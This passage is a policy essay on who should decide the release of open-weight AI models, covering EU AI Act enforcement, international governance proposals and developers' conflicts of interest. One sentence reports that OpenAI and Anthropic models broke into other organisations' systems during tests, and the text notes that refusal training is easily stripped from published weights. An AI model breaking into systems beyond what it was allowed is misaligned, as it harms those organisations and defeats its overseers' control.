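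Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, so notice can be due months before the model is finished. According to recital 112, early notice matters especially for models that a developer plans to release openly, because compliance is harder to secure after release.

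A developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the computing power used. The developer carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because they don't remove the model's underlying capabilities. But the Commission treats "most advanced" as a standard that changes over time, so developers of open models may claim that theirs don't qualify because they usually lag behind hosted models. The guidelines don't specify how large a lag would be enough.

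Distillation creates another gap. A developer that distills a stronger model must count the calculations used to generate the training examples, unless the examples are public, but not those used to train the stronger model. A distilled model could therefore be very capable while staying far below the 10^25 threshold.

The Commission can deal with such cases by designating a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, including test results and the model's reach. Under one criterion, a model is presumed to have a wide reach if it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This criterion works better for hosted services than for open-weight models, because people can usually download weights without registering with the developer.

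An official scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI developers, can prompt a designation. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. An alert allows the Commission to act but does not oblige it to.

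### What an open licence changes

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there.

The exemption covers fewer models than are commonly called "open". The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or requires companies with many users to request separate permission. Meta's Llama licences have included such a condition for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A licence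 can still forbid particular dangerous uses, as long as the limits are proportionate.

The exemption does not apply to a model with systemic risk, and its developer also takes on the duties in Article 55. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft or attack.

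Some of these duties make little sense for published weights. The developer will hear of few incidents involving private copies, and protecting the weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them. The duty to reduce risk is still demanding. Anyone can remove a published model's refusal training in minutes, so a developer assessing the risk honestly has to assume that someone will. If the model would be dangerous without its safeguards, the developer can hardly meet its duty and publish the weights too. The Act therefore comes close to forbidding the most dangerous open releases, but the developer first judges whether its own release is one of them.

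### What the Code of Practice asks for before release

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into concrete steps. Signing is voluntary. For a model with systemic risk, the developer promises to:

1. Write a safety framework and confirm it at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.
2. Assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation.
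3. Bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds nobody qualified.
4. Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria it has set in its framework, and hold the model back if it is not.
5. Give the AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on the market.

The timing of the report is a serious problem for open weights. If officials find a fault a week after launch, thousands of people may already have downloaded the weights. The developer can send the full report up to 15 working days late if it provides a shorter one at launch. A better rule for open releases would require developers to submit the full report and give the office's testers access to the weights several weeks before publication.

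A developer that doesn't sign the code of practice must show in some other way that it complies with the law, and the Commission warns that non-signatories may receive more demands for information. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, and calls Meta the most prominent company not to sign. The Commission's August 2025 list included none of the large Chinese developers, which now publish most of the capable open models. The law still applies to them if they supply the EU market, but they have not promised to follow the code.

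### From a demand for documents to a recall

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult a board of member state representatives. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

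Open weights make evaluation easier in one respect, because the office's testers can download the model and fine-tune it as an attacker would. They still need the developer to tell them what the training data contained and what earlier tests found.

Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer ignores the request, Article 101 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a developer that withholds information or access.

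The Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk under Article 93 only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article doesn't repeat that test for withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". A developer would probably argue in court that the most drastic measures need at least as much evidence.

| Power | Effect on a hosted model | Effect on published weights |
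|---|---|---|
| Demand information | The developer must answer or risk a fine | The same |
| Evaluate the model | Testers need access from the developer | Testers can download the model but need the developer's records |
| Require a safer version | The developer can replace the model for all users | The developer can post a new file, but old copies still work |
| Restrict or withdraw | The developer can end access in the EU | The developer stops distributing the file; others may continue |
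| Recall | The developer can switch the model off | Existing copies still work |
| Fine | The developer stands to lose EU customers as well as money | The same for a developer with business in the EU; otherwise hard to collect |

Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under Article 101. Outsiders have fewer options. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is for companies whose own AI systems use the model they are complaining about, so a hospital that merely fears an attack by someone with a copy of the weights could not use it.

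### How far a recall reaches

The AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it returned, taken out of service or disabled. A developer of open weights can't do any of these to copies that other people have downloaded. People download gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, so a recall order against an equally popular model one month after release would come after roughly 3 million downloads. Many of those would be repeat downloads by the same users, but an attacker could misuse the model with a single copy.

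Like the American ban MacCarthy proposes, an order could still end most commercial use of a model. The developer would also know that its next release would get close attention.

The Commission's power over websites that host weights is weaker. Its guidelines treat a company that develops a model and uploads it to another company's repository as the provider, so Hugging Face does not have to answer an Article 93 request about somebody else's model. A volunteer who reposts an unaltered copy has not developed anything, so he is probably not a provider either. The EU's Digital Services Act might help, because a website can lose its protection from liability if it knowingly keeps illegal content online. However, it is unsettled whether the weights of a withdrawn model are illegal content. Hugging Face might well remove them voluntarily, but copies would remain elsewhere.

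The AI Office also has little authority over people who alter a model. The Commission generally treats them as providers only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that means about 1.3 × 10^25 calculations, more than the threshold for a systemic-risk model. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of this. Someone who removed them and posted the result would not normally have any of a provider's duties, however dangerous the new version was.

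The threshold protects volunteers and small companies from rules they could not follow. The Commission justifies it partly by saying that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. Smaller modifications are foreseeable, so the developer should have to consider them before publishing the weights. SB 1047 would have divided responsibility similarly, with the threshold set at $10 million spent on fine-tuning.

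### Whether the office can act before publication

The Commission's power over open-weight models depends largely on whether it can stop a first release, because it can do little once the weights are published. The Act is unclear on whether it has that authority.

As IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains, the Act regulates models on the EU market and excludes those in research or development before they reach it. A "provider" is someone who develops a model and places it on the market. A developer that has not yet published its model could therefore argue that it is not a provider and that the Commission has no power over it.

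But Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission even before they finish training, which would be impossible if nobody became a provider until release. The Commission also considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the main training run, and expects risk assessment to continue from then on. Article 93 covers restrictions on "making available on the market", and the Act defines placing a model on the market as making it available for the first time, so an order under Article 93 could arguably cover a model's first release.

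The Commission has the better argument about duties, since the notification rule would otherwise achieve little. Its power to forbid a first release is less certain. The Commission's guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

The Commission could avoid some of this uncertainty by negotiating. Article 93 lets the AI Office open a "structured dialogue" with a developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. A developer might promise, for instance, to give the office's testers its next model 30 days before publishing the weights. If the Commission made that promise binding, the office would have something close to a power to delay the release.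 The developer would have to make the offer, but a company that wanted to end an inquiry would have good reason to do so.

### A developer with no office in Europe

Suppose a Singapore developer called Calloway decides on 1 February 2027 to train a model with 4 × 10^25 calculations. It should notify the Commission by 15 February. Article 54 also requires it to appoint a representative in the EU before release, because it is based elsewhere and the open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Calloway does neither, and on 7 June it posts the weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download. It charges nothing, but it hopes to attract customers to its paid services, so the release is still a commercial activity under the Act.

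On 14 June the scientific panel alerts the AI Office that the model can break into hospital networks. The office asks Calloway for its test results and gets no reply. Its own testers download the model and confirm the danger by 28 June. The Commission now wants the model withdrawn, but an EU market surveillance regulation, discussed in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives Calloway procedural rights that normally include at least ten working days to respond. The Commission therefore issues its request on 12 July, five weeks after publication. At 100,000 downloads a day, the model would have been downloaded 3.5 million times by then. If the Commission treated the case as urgent and skipped the waiting period, the figure would be 2.1 million. Both figures assume a far faster investigation than most regulators manage.

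If Calloway ignores the request, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million, because 3% of its €200 million annual turnover would be only €6 million and the higher limit applies. Collecting the money would be hard, because Calloway has no assets in the EU and courts elsewhere rarely enforce foreign regulatory fines. The Commission has more influence if Calloway wants European customers or investors. If it doesn't, the Commission can do little except warn people and ask websites to help.

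Calloway might also try to avoid the law by forbidding use in the EU. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer supplying a model outside the EU clearly excludes the European market, another company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the provider. Meta's terms for Llama 4 denied rights to individuals and companies based in the EU. But the exclusion is hardly clear if people in the EU can still download the model, and a licence clause wouldn't stop a European criminal from using it.

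### The record since August 2026

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. An understaffed AI Office lets through releases that nobody has examined, unlike an understaffed licensing office.

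WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm blog, reports that developers of models published before 2 August 2025 also have extra time to comply, generally until 2 August 2027. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, so its deadline will come three years after people started downloading it. The same blog reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and use formal powers only if those fail.

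On 9 October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the scientific panel that the first information requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. A developer of open weights can answer fully about evaluation and about security before release, but has little to report about monitoring.

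On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Constantin writes that both companies had already handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests. A broad ruling in the companies' favour would weaken the Commission's claim to authority over any model before release. The Commission could still act after a hosted model is released, but for open-weight models it might lose its only useful opportunity to intervene.

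By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open that month or slip to January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

A formal investigation can take years. The Commission opened one into the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. At the current pace, open models would catch up with the best hosted models of the day about six times in two years. The Commission can act faster when it wants a model withdrawn, because it doesn't have to fine the developer first, but it hasn't yet shown how quickly it could do so against a developer that had just published its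 weights.

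## International bodies as deciders

Neither the AI Office nor Congress can protect residents from a model that somebody publishes elsewhere. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty, lets a country refuse a shipment of genetically modified seed, but no country can easily refuse a file that its residents can download. Supporters of international control conclude that no single state should be able to approve a release on everyone's behalf. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adds that national rules may fail even inside the country that adopts them, because both AI products and the effects of misuse cross borders.

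The problem gets worse as more states can approve releases on their own. Suppose 20 states each have a 5% chance of wrongly approving a particular dangerous model. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would approve it would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Real regulators would read similar test results and make similar mistakes, which would lower the figure, but a developer could also move to the state that seemed most likely to approve its model.

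The case for international authority over weight releases depends on the harm being very large as well as irreversible, because scientific papers also cross every border and few people want an international body to approve each one. The same reasoning applies to refusals, since a state that blocks a useful model also decides for hospitals and students in countries that cannot build their own. If every affected country had to consent, a single refusal would stop a release, and open models would probably disappear.

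### Three designs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, which would license their own developers. Civil aviation works similarly. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, sets safety standards and audits governments, while national authorities license airlines and pilots.

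Other proposals are modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has supported a similar body for AI, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Ho and colleagues describe an organisation that would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps inspect large data centres.

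Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, want to stop anyone from building an AI capable of destroying humanity. Their 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, makes the most far-reaching proposal. Its draft treaty would limit how much computing power developers can use in training, so that the most dangerous weights would never exist.

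| | Certification of states | Inspection agency | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | A board of states with and without leading AI companies, technical experts and civil society | Ho and colleagues leave this open; the IAEA guarantees board seats to the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology | The United States and China, each with a veto; they could admit others |
| Who verifies | National regulators check developers, and the organisation checks the regulators | International inspectors | A technical body, American and Chinese inspectors, and both countries' intelligence services |
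| What happens to a state that refuses | Members stop buying its AI products and may stop selling it chips | It may lose access to AI technology or computing power; the IAEA can refer violations to the UN Security Council | Members cut off its supply of AI chips, then impose sanctions and, as a last resort, may sabotage or bomb its data centres |

### How each would have handled gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with about 5 × 10^24 calculations. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a licence for training that uses more than roughly 10^24. Under their proposal, OpenAI would have had to give an American regulator details of the planned training, and either OpenAI or an outside tester would have assessed the risks. The international organisation would have audited the American licensing system but would not have ruled on the model. Another country that objected to the release could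 have complained that the United States was breaking the common standards, but it would have had no vote on the release.

Trager and colleagues want regulators to require safeguards against forbidden kinds of fine-tuning and unauthorised copying of weights. OpenAI could not have maintained either safeguard after publishing the weights, so this part of the scheme might have ruled out an open release. Trager and colleagues also mention "guidance on model sharing", so a real standard would have to state when a developer may publish.

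International bodies would enforce their decisions by restricting trade, which has a good record in aviation. The FAA can ban a country's airlines if its government falls short of international standards. Worldwide, accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times more passengers. But aviation rules are easier to enforce because an aircraft has to land at an airport, where officials can turn it away. Under the proposed import rule, members would refuse goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, but a customs officer can't see whether a furniture maker used an uncertified open model to design a chair. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products.

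To rule on the release of gpt-oss-120b, an AI inspection agency would have needed more power than the IAEA, which verifies what countries do with nuclear material but leaves the licensing of reactors to national regulators. The agency would have had to obtain the weights, fine-tune them as an attacker would, and put the results to a vote. Inspecting data centres could reveal that a company had trained a large model, but not that it planned to publish it, so developers would need a separate legal duty to submit their models.

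Governments may refuse such inspections because they fear that inspectors will pass secrets to rivals. Trager and colleagues keep national regulators in charge partly for this reason, and note that less advanced states apparently used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. The fear is less serious for a model that its developer is about to release to everyone, although its training methods may still be secret. But if the agency refused a release, it would need very good security, because it would hold a copy of a model it had found too dangerous to publish.

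Under the draft treaty, OpenAI could not lawfully have trained gpt-oss-120b, because training it took five times the proposed limit of 10^24 calculations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. The treaty would forbid publishing research that could help build superintelligence, but it has no general ban on publishing weights. A developer with an approved model could presumably post the weights online.

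Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using open models already available. They would limit further training of those models to 10^23 calculations. This would prevent major upgrades, but removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation. By their estimate, 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips need about a week to perform even 10^22 calculations, the level at which monitoring would begin. The treaty would therefore do little to stop criminals from using today's open models.

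A fixed limit also allows more capable models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match gpt-oss-120b within the limit after about 18 months. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into more efficient training, which would restrict scientists much more than requiring a licence to publish weights.

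### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Governments once considered giving an international body direct control over a dangerous technology. In March 1946 a committee of American officials and advisers doubted that inspectors alone could stop countries from secretly turning civilian nuclear work into bombs. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run the most dangerous plants. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the UN, adding punishments for violators that no country could veto. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

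Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy atomic bombs before agreeing on controls. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto and objected to foreign control of its nuclear industry. At the end of December a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

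Mistrust was one reason for the failure, and another was that the country that was behind would have had to stop catching up while the leader kept its bombs. China could see a ban on publishing weights the same way. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, so the ban would restrict China more than the United States unless it also limited hosted models. Scher and colleagues propose a training limit that would apply to both countries, and they acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead.

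The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was less ambitious than earlier proposals for nuclear control but achieved more. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and 191 states eventually joined. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and acquired nuclear weapons, while North Korea left and did the same. A nuclear treaty can still work despite a few such failures, because a country that builds a bomb doesn't give copies to everyone else. But if one country stayed outside an agreement on open weights, models released there could be used all over the world.

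### The public-domain exemption in export controls

Countries already coordinate controls on sensitive software through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996 and has 42 members. Members agree on a list of weapons and of civilian technologies with military uses, and each government decides under its own law whether to license an export. But the controls exempt software in the public domain, meaning anything available without restrictions on passing it on, even if ordinary copyright applies.

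If members put model weights on the list, this exemption could mean that a company needs a licence to send its weights privately to one foreign customer but not to post them for everyone. The withdrawn American rule on exporting weights also exempted published weights.

The exemption makes sense for most software, since a licence cannot make public information secret again. Members could still add an exception requiring developers to get permission before first publishing a dangerous model. But members decide by consensus, so any of them, including Russia, could block the change. China is not a member and would not be bound by it.

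### Speed, vetoes and representation

An international body may be too slow to decide on releases, because open models catch up with the best hosted ones in about four months. Ho and colleagues accept that international standard-setting is usually slow. Trager and colleagues point out that 52 governments negotiated the founding treaty of civil aviation in little more than a month in 1944, but the treaty did not take effect until April 1947.

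An international body could agree on tests and thresholds and leave national regulators to apply them to each release, so it would not need to examine every model itself. Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group of leading AI states might deal with urgent risks first. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body they propose tighten limits on training immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it. A similar emergency power could delay the release of a model's weights while governments discussed it.

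Vetoes are harder to deal with. Baruch tried to remove them and lost Soviet support, but a body that keeps them may be unable to act against its strongest members. Under the draft treaty, a surprise inspection needs the agreement of both the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own data centres, leaving the other to rely on its intelligence services. Trager and colleagues reply that powerful states may not join unless they get extra influence.

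The harm a veto does depends on what happens when members disagree. In the Security Council, a permanent member's veto stops the others from acting. If a release needed the consent of both the United States and China, a disagreement would keep the weights private. That is the safer result, because the two governments could still allow publication later. But this rule would also let the United States block DeepSeek, or China block OpenAI, for commercial reasons. To limit such abuse, a hold could lapse after 60 days unless a majority of the other members supported it.

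Trager and colleagues note that none of the Security Council's five permanent members wants small groups to gain the ability to threaten them, for instance through open models. This shared interest gives the United States and China a reason to agree on the most dangerous open releases, even while they compete in other areas.

Most countries would have no veto, although their residents would face the same risks and might lose more from restrictions. Özcan and colleagues cite data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier. GitHub also reported a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America, which it linked indirectly to open AI tools. A company in Nairobi that runs an open model on its own computers can keep working if the US government orders an American provider to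 cut off foreign customers, as it did with Anthropic in June.

Trager and colleagues would reserve seats on the organisation's board for countries without leading AI companies, and the organisation could monitor developers for governments that lack the staff. Ho and colleagues suggest that an international partnership could offer members access to advanced AI to encourage countries to join. Neither idea guarantees smaller states much power, since decisions by consensus tend to favour powerful states.

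Separate voting groups would give smaller states more influence. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power. An AI body could similarly require each release to win a majority among states with leading developers and another among the rest. Smaller states could then block a release they considered reckless, but they would still need the support of states with leading developers to get a model they needed released.

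### What exists in 2026

No international body can block a weight release. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research for governments without prescribing policy. The Dialogue is a forum for governments and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Its listed topics include the development of open AI models, but it cannot make binding rules about them.

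National AI institutes also cooperate on testing. In November 2024, ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya but not China, launched an international network. They compare methods and run joint tests, which could give regulators common evidence about a model, but the network cannot approve or refuse a release.

Political agreement on open weights is limited. Özcan and colleagues report that at a Paris summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed the development of open-source AI for the public. Their declaration did not address the problems particular to advanced models, and neither the United States nor Britain signed it.

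President Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits but did not mention open weights. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. On 11 November, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the talks had begun.

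An incident channel would come too late for open weights. It would help more if the two governments promised to warn each other several weeks before a developer published a model with dangerous biological or hacking abilities. Scher and colleagues also recommend that the United States start working with China now on common standards for evaluating open models' biological and other weapons risks. Each country would still make its own release decisions, but regulators in both could use the same tests to compare American and Chinese models.

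## Conflicts of interest when the developer decides alone

Proposals to take the release decision away from developers often assume that a company judges its own models too generously. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Beyond Open vs. Closed* that a few for-profit companies had made most release decisions for highly capable models through "an internal, largely private weighing" of factors such as commercial incentives. The group, which included people from leading AI laboratories, also found no compelling evidence that a major company had published an open model it clearly shouldn't have. But biased judgment does little damage while models are too weak to cause a disaster, so a good record up to 2024 is weak evidence of how well companies will judge models that can break into company networks.

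### Motives for publishing and for withholding

A developer can profit from either choice, and can give a public-spirited reason for both.

| Choice | What the developer can gain | Public reason it can give |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | Outside programmers build tools for its model and find faults for free | Openness speeds up research |
| Publish the weights | A free model forces rivals to cut the price of a paid one | No single company should control AI |
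| Publish the weights | Researchers who want credit for their work are easier to recruit | Science depends on sharing |
| Publish the weights | Its government gains prestige and may return the favour | The world needs a model with the right values |
| Keep them private | Customers have to pay for access | The operator can stop abuse |
| Keep them private | Rivals cannot easily copy the model | Criminals and hostile states cannot get it |

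Any of these public reasons may be sincere and correct, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether they are sincere, because a developer that cared only about money would give the same ones.

An outside veto would correct only one of the two biases, because it could stop a developer that played down the dangers of publishing weights but couldn't force one that exaggerated them to publish.

### Meta's changes of position

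Meta has argued for both openness and caution within a few years. *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a July 2024 essay by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was unusually frank about the company's interests. Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and Zuckerberg didn't want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. If Llama became a standard, other companies would improve the tools around it. Publishing Llama cost Meta little revenue because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Earlier that year, he had told investors that open source also helped Meta recruit. He also argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them.

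In July 2025 he was more guarded. He wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns, so the company had to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models because only selected partners could build on it, though Meta hoped to open later versions. In The Next Web's (2026) view, Meta was protecting its technical advances from rivals trying to catch up.

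On 10 August, Zuckerberg changed course again and promised in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* to resume open releases. Meta published the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, the same day. It also promised to open the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). On 15 October, it published the 816 billion weights of Muse Spark Open.

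Under its 2024 safety argument, Meta should have kept publishing its best models, because the benefits of wide scrutiny grow as models become more capable. Its caution in 2025 better explains the closed launch in April, but does not by itself explain why Meta published a later version six months afterwards. One possible reason is that Chinese developers had released strong open models in the meantime, so Meta's would add less risk. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives another possible reason, extra safety training for the open version, but this is weak because fine-tuning can remove such training with little compute.

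If business motives drove Meta's decisions, we would expect it to publish freely while it had no model to sell and become more protective once it did. Its record fits that fairly well. In the August essay, Zuckerberg planned to charge people who wanted more computing power, and the licence for Muse Spark Open has "limited commercial terms" that let many but not all developers use it for free. But a purely commercial Meta might also have kept its best model closed in October. Since business motives can explain either choice after the fact, Meta's record doesn't prove that they decided the matter.

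Meta's policy requests are easier to connect with its interests. Zuckerberg asked for looser American rules on training data and for freedom to distil other companies' models, and warned that delaying American releases by even a month could be dangerous. The essay never mentions advertising, as PPC Land points out, although Meta earned $59.36 billion from it in a single quarter. But self-interest doesn't make an argument wrong. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has long opposed Meta's business model, called the essay self-serving but agreed with its defence of open source.

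His approach to biological risk is more worrying. He wrote that Meta should adjust its strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". That could work for a hosted model, but once weights are published, a change in strategy would protect people only from later models.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has the chief AI officer and a director who reports to that officer rate a model's risk, and lets either of them approve its deployment. Zuckerberg wrote in August that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker", and promised to let Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria and review each release, although he controls the shareholder vote that elects them. When Meta published Muse Spark Open, it said that the model had met its thresholds and that a full evaluation report would follow soon. If outside experts found a mistake in that report, it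 would be too late to affect the release.

### When a rival has already released

Some safety frameworks let a company loosen its safeguards after a competitor's release. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar provision, with a promise to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

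Competitors' releases play a less direct role in Meta's framework. A model can be rated "critical", the highest risk level, if its deployment could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta cannot reduce that risk. Once a rival's model enabled the same attack, Meta's model would no longer uniquely enable it. But Meta's model would still be rated "high" if it could contribute substantially to the attack, and Meta promises to reduce the risk of "high" and "critical" models to "moderate or lower" before deployment.

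These clauses have a reasonable purpose. If a dangerous capability is already available, one company's restraint may do little except send customers to a reckless rival. But the company losing those customers also decides whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, which is a conflict of interest. Looser standards can also spread, because if one developer relaxes its safeguards in response to a rival, a third can cite both to justify doing the same.

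A rival's launch of a hosted model is also a poor reason to publish weights, because the rival can restore its safeguards or switch the model off. For open releases, such a clause should apply only when someone has already published weights with the same dangerous ability and an outside tester has confirmed this.

### Evidence from drug trials and the 737 MAX

Nobody has measured how much self-interest distorts weight release decisions, but researchers have measured its effects on drug trials. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017), in the Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, combined evidence from 75 papers on studies of drugs and medical devices. They compared studies that the manufacturer had sponsored with other studies:

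| Finding in the study | How much likelier in sponsored studies | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment works | 1.27 times | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 times | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times, but too uncertain to interpret | 0.64 to 2.93 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

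The sponsored studies were about as good as the others on most standard measures of quality, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment, so careless methods did not explain the gap. But a company can compare its drug with a weak competitor, give the competitor at a poor dose, or stress the outcomes that look best. Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) examined company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other, and found that the sponsor's own drug came out ahead in 90% of them and that different companies' trials contradicted one another.

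A developer that decides alone whether to release a model's weights also chooses how to assess the risk. For gpt-oss, OpenAI picked the tests, the danger threshold and the main comparison model, its own o3. A developer can make these choices in good faith and still favour the answer it hopes for.

The drug evidence has limits, since companies may sponsor trials of drugs that are more likely to work, which would explain part of the difference. A bias of this size would rarely make a clearly dangerous model look safe, and would matter most for borderline models, where the tests leave room for judgement.

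Drug regulators at least check a company's data before approving its product. For the 737 MAX, the FAA left much of the checking to Boeing employees. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the expense of retraining pilots in simulators, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required such training. The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds.

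Investigators for a U.S. House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had not told the FAA about the ten-second result. They also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who performed work on the FAA's behalf. Of those who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The two crashes eventually cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, so the company had a strong financial reason to prevent them. That incentive did not protect the public, because staff were under pressure to meet a schedule and keep costs down long before anyone knew there would be a crash. This is a serious problem for the argument that reputation and liability will keep AI developers careful. Still, a conflict of interest makes bad decisions more likely, not inevitable. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer.

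### The charge against closed developers

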